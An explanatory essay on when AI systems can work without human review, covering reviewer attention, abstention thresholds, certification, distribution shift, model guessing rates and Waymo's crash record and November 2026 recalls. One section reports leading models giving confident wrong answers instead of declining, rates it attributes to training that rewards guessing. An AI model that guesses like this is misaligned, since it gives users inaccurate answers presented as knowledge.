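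People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the pictures did, they missed about 30%. Reading a medical note is a different task, and a trained reviewer may do better than a volunteer. But if rarity affects reviewers in the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves.

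Under the formula, the fewer errors reviewers fix, the easier it is to justify dropping them. The physicians who signed the dictated notes from 2016 fixed only about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them. With r at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the threshold for a $500 error rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. A hospital whose software has an error rate of 0.6% should then keep reviewers who fix 80% of errors but drop those who fix only half. The software is no safer when the reviewers are worse, and the hospital might do better to improve the review. The hospital can measure r by planting known errors in a few notes, counting how many the reviewers find and removing the rest.

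### Passing on the doubtful cases

With abstention, the software gives each case a confidence score and passes cases that score below a threshold to a person. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) traces the mathematics to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer if declining carries a penalty.

Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 notes, of which 100 contain an error that costs $500. The software's confidence scores place 6,000 notes in a high-confidence group with 6 errors, 3,000 in a middle group with 24 errors, and 1,000 in a low-confidence group with 70 errors. As before, review costs $2 per note and catches 80% of errors.

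| Notes the software files itself (coverage) | Error rate among these notes | Errors left in all 10,000 notes | Cost of reviews and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 100 | $50,000 |
| 90% | 0.33% | 44 | $24,000 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 25 | $20,400 |
| 0% | – | 20 | $30,000 |

The cheapest choice is to review the 4,000 notes in the middle and low groups. The formula has to be applied to each group separately, and the middle group's error rate of 0.8% is above the 0.5% threshold. This is easy to miss because the average error rate at 90% coverage is 0.33%, which is below the threshold only because the high-confidence group is so large.

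Abstention may also help reviewers stay attentive, because errors are more common in the notes they see. In this example, 2.4% of those notes contain an error, compared with 1% if reviewers saw every note and 7% if they saw only the low-confidence group.

All this depends on errors getting low confidence scores. Doku proves that a stricter threshold never lowers the accuracy of the accepted cases if and only if the cases in any band of confidence are right no more often than the cases above that band. Doku tested this condition on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the confidence score. The score worked when the uncertainty came from a lack of data, as with a new user. It failed when the system had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, because many old ratings give high confidence even if tastes have changed. Raising the threshold then lowered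 accuracy as often as dropping cases at random did. Scores that measured disagreement between several models, or took account of how recent the ratings were, did better but didn't fully solve the problem.

Another common approach is to train a second program to recognise exceptional cases. In Doku's tests, such a program ranked a true exception above an ordinary case about 71% of the time on the training data and about 62% of the time on new data. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

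### How evaluators certify a threshold

A hospital that picks the threshold with the best results on its test data will tend to pick one that was lucky. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, describe a procedure that avoids this. The evaluator first fixes the confidence score and a list of thresholds, from strict to lenient, and only then collects a fresh sample of cases with known answers. At the strictest threshold, the software accepts n cases and gets E of them wrong. The threshold passes if

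P(at most E errors in n cases, if the true error rate were α) ≤ γ

where α is the highest error rate the evaluator will tolerate and γ is the accepted risk of a false pass. The evaluator then tries the next threshold and continues until one fails. The last threshold that passed is the one to use.

When there are no errors, this is the exact version of the rule of three. If α is 10% and γ is 5%, 29 accepted cases without an error are enough, because 0.9^29 is 4.7%.

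A system that meets the standard can still fail to get a certificate, because proving that its error rate is slightly below the limit takes a very large number of test cases. Priye and colleagues consider software that is allowed to be wrong in up to 10% of the cases it accepts and is actually wrong in 5%. For an 80% chance of passing, the test needs 179 accepted cases. If the evaluator wants separate guarantees for 50 groups, such as 50 medical specialties, and 95% confidence in all of them together, each group needs 450. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each group needs 13,407, or about 670,000 in total.

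Separate guarantees are worth some of this effort. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, give the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the cases it will be given. It can satisfy a 90% guarantee by covering those cases, even if it fails on every new one. They suggest training a small second model on recent cases to predict where the first will fail, which takes much less data than retraining the first.

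Priye and colleagues also measured how much work is left for software after certification. They tested one model in each of four fields.

| Task | Accuracy if the model answers everything | Coverage when at least 80% of accepted cases must be right | Coverage when at least 90% must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and calling software tools | 83% | 79% | 17% |
| Blocking abusive comments | 89% | 100% | 97% |
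| Classifying skin lesions | 86% | 100% | 52% |
| Recommending films | 76% | 65% | 32% |

The tool-calling model is only slightly less accurate than the one for skin lesions, but at the 90% standard it can handle only a third as many cases. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much work a system can do alone. The tool-calling model, Qwen2.5-14B, is old and small, and a current leading model would probably handle many more cases. But the 90% standard used in these tests allows a 10% error rate, which is 20 times the threshold for a $500 error and far too lax for most unsupervised use.

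### When the mix of requests changes

A certificate applies only to cases like those in the sample. Priye and colleagues tested this on CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, some of which are out of scope, meaning the assistant wasn't designed to handle them. In the original pool, 6.25% of requests were out of scope, and the standard was 90% *precision*, the share of accepted cases that are right.

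When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, precision fell to 0.753, so about a quarter of the accepted cases were wrong, although the software and its threshold had not changed. Reweighting the old sample to match the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but coverage fell to 0.455, so people had to handle more than half of the requests. This reweighting also required knowing the new mix exactly. When the team estimated the mix from the incoming requests, coverage was 0.687 but precision was only 0.867, below the standard.

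Reweighting can't help when the same requests start to produce more errors. A simulation of this problem turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, a new sample with fresh labels brought precision back to 0.913, with coverage of 0.517. At 10%, no threshold passed in any run, so the software had to send every request to a person. This is safe, but it happens only if somebody notices the change and collects new labels. A monitor that checked 5% of requests detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

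These experiments used small language models that sort requests into categories, so we can infer little about current assistants from the exact losses. But the change in case mix described earlier can affect any fixed threshold. A hospital should therefore let the share of notes passed to people rise when needed. If it budgets for reviewers to see 10% of notes and the mix gets harder, somebody will be tempted to lower the threshold.

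### How often leading models guess

The leading models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of all the questions it did not answer correctly.

In results that Artificial Analysis published in late October and November 2026, this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

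The next table converts the rate into the share of answers that are wrong, because the two are easily confused. The calculation treats every model as able to answer 60% of the questions correctly without guessing. In reality that percentage differs between models, so the table shows only the effect of guessing.

| Hallucination rate | Questions answered (coverage) | Wrong answers among those given |
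|---|---|---|
| 59% | 84% | 28% |
| 50% | 80% | 25% |
| 11% | 64% | 7% |
| 4% | 62% | 3% |

Two models with the same knowledge can thus differ tenfold in how often they give users a wrong answer. The model that guesses least loses very few correct answers, because nearly all the questions it declines are ones it would have got wrong. Frequent guessing is therefore more likely to come from training and testing that reward guesses, as Kalai and colleagues argued, than to be an unavoidable result of limited knowledge.

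A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 67% of the questions correctly. Those older results aren't comparable with newer ones, because the firm removed the easiest questions in October, which lowered most models' overall scores.

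AA-Omniscience tests factual recall, but an agent at work can often look facts up, and its typical errors may be misreading an instruction or skipping a step. A company can be more or less careful with a model depending on how often it guesses on the test, but still has to measure how often the model abstains on the company's own tasks.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxi service is one of the clearest examples of an AI system working unsupervised where an error can kill someone.

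Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It says they were involved in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 expected of human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%. The cars were still involved in about 180 injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

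Waymo produced this analysis itself, using crash reports that federal regulators require. It published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and made the data available for download. The analysis raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which favours Waymo. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

IIHS checked the claim independently, using data from about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and minor scrapes that a human driver wouldn't have reported, it found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The mileage data still came from Waymo, the only company that voluntarily publishes it, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

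Neither analysis shows whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare fatal crashes separately, which is consistent with RAND's estimate that such a comparison would take 275 million miles without a single death. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, points out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so versions no longer on the road drove many of the miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

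The crash rate also applies only to the places where Waymo chooses to drive. Its analysis covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. Before November, the company allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). These limits are a form of abstention that applies to whole kinds of road instead of single decisions.

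When a car meets a confusing situation, it can also contact a remote agent, who gives it information or advice but doesn't steer. According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty in February for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Only a special team in the United States, which deals with crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car (The Star, 2026, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*). Reimer therefore prefers to call the cars "highly automated". The software and these people together produced the 82% reduction, much as the dictation software and the people who corrected it produced the error rate of the signed notes from 2016.

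### The freeway suspension and recalls of November 2026

On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

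It was the second such pause that year. After similar incidents led to the first in May, Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides starting in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned incidents involving closed freeway lanes. There were eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

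The other recall concerned intersections where police officers direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before filing the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Updates don't always work, however. In late 2025 Waymo released one that was meant to make its cars wait for school buses whose red lights are flashing, and federal investigators are examining whether it failed. By Waymo's own account, the update was already in place when most of the violations occurred.

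These failures are compatible with the crash figures. The closed-lane incidents happened on freeways, which the analysis leaves out, and injured nobody, so they wouldn't have counted as injury crashes anyway. They also clustered in particular situations that the software handled badly, and every car ran much the same software. An average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles doesn't show how a car will behave when workers have closed a lane.

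### What carries over to offices and hospitals

Waymo's case shows that a system doesn't have to be free of errors before people stop supervising each decision. It also suggests an approach in which operators start the system on the kinds of work where tests show a low error rate, give it a way to get human help, and withdraw it from any kind of work where it keeps failing. A hospital could take the same approach with an ambient scribe by allowing unreviewed notes for routine follow-up visits but not for new prescriptions.

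Abstaining is in one respect easier in an office than on the road. A car that abstains on a freeway has to get somewhere safe, and stopping can itself cause a crash. A note or invoice that the system is unsure about can wait in a queue until someone has time to look at it, unless it is urgent.

Finding the errors is much harder. People notice a crash, and regulators require the company to report it. A wrong dose in a medical record is easy to miss, and a clinic that stops reviewing notes loses its main way of finding errors in them. It would have to keep checking a random sample, which finds rare errors slowly.

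Waymo could also compare its cars with human drivers because the police have recorded crashes for decades. Few hospitals know how often their doctors' own notes contain a harmful error. Without that figure, a hospital can calculate whether review is worth its cost, but not whether unreviewed AI notes are better or worse than the doctors' notes they replace.

Responsibility is also less clear for AI scribes than for self-driving cars. Waymo develops the software and runs the cars, so it can pull the whole fleet off freeways within days. An AI scribe's developer, the hospital that buys it and the doctor who uses it are usually separate, and each may expect one of the others to be watching for errors. Before a hospital drops review, the three would have to agree on who samples the notes, who can switch the scribe off and who pays when a patient gets the wrong drug.
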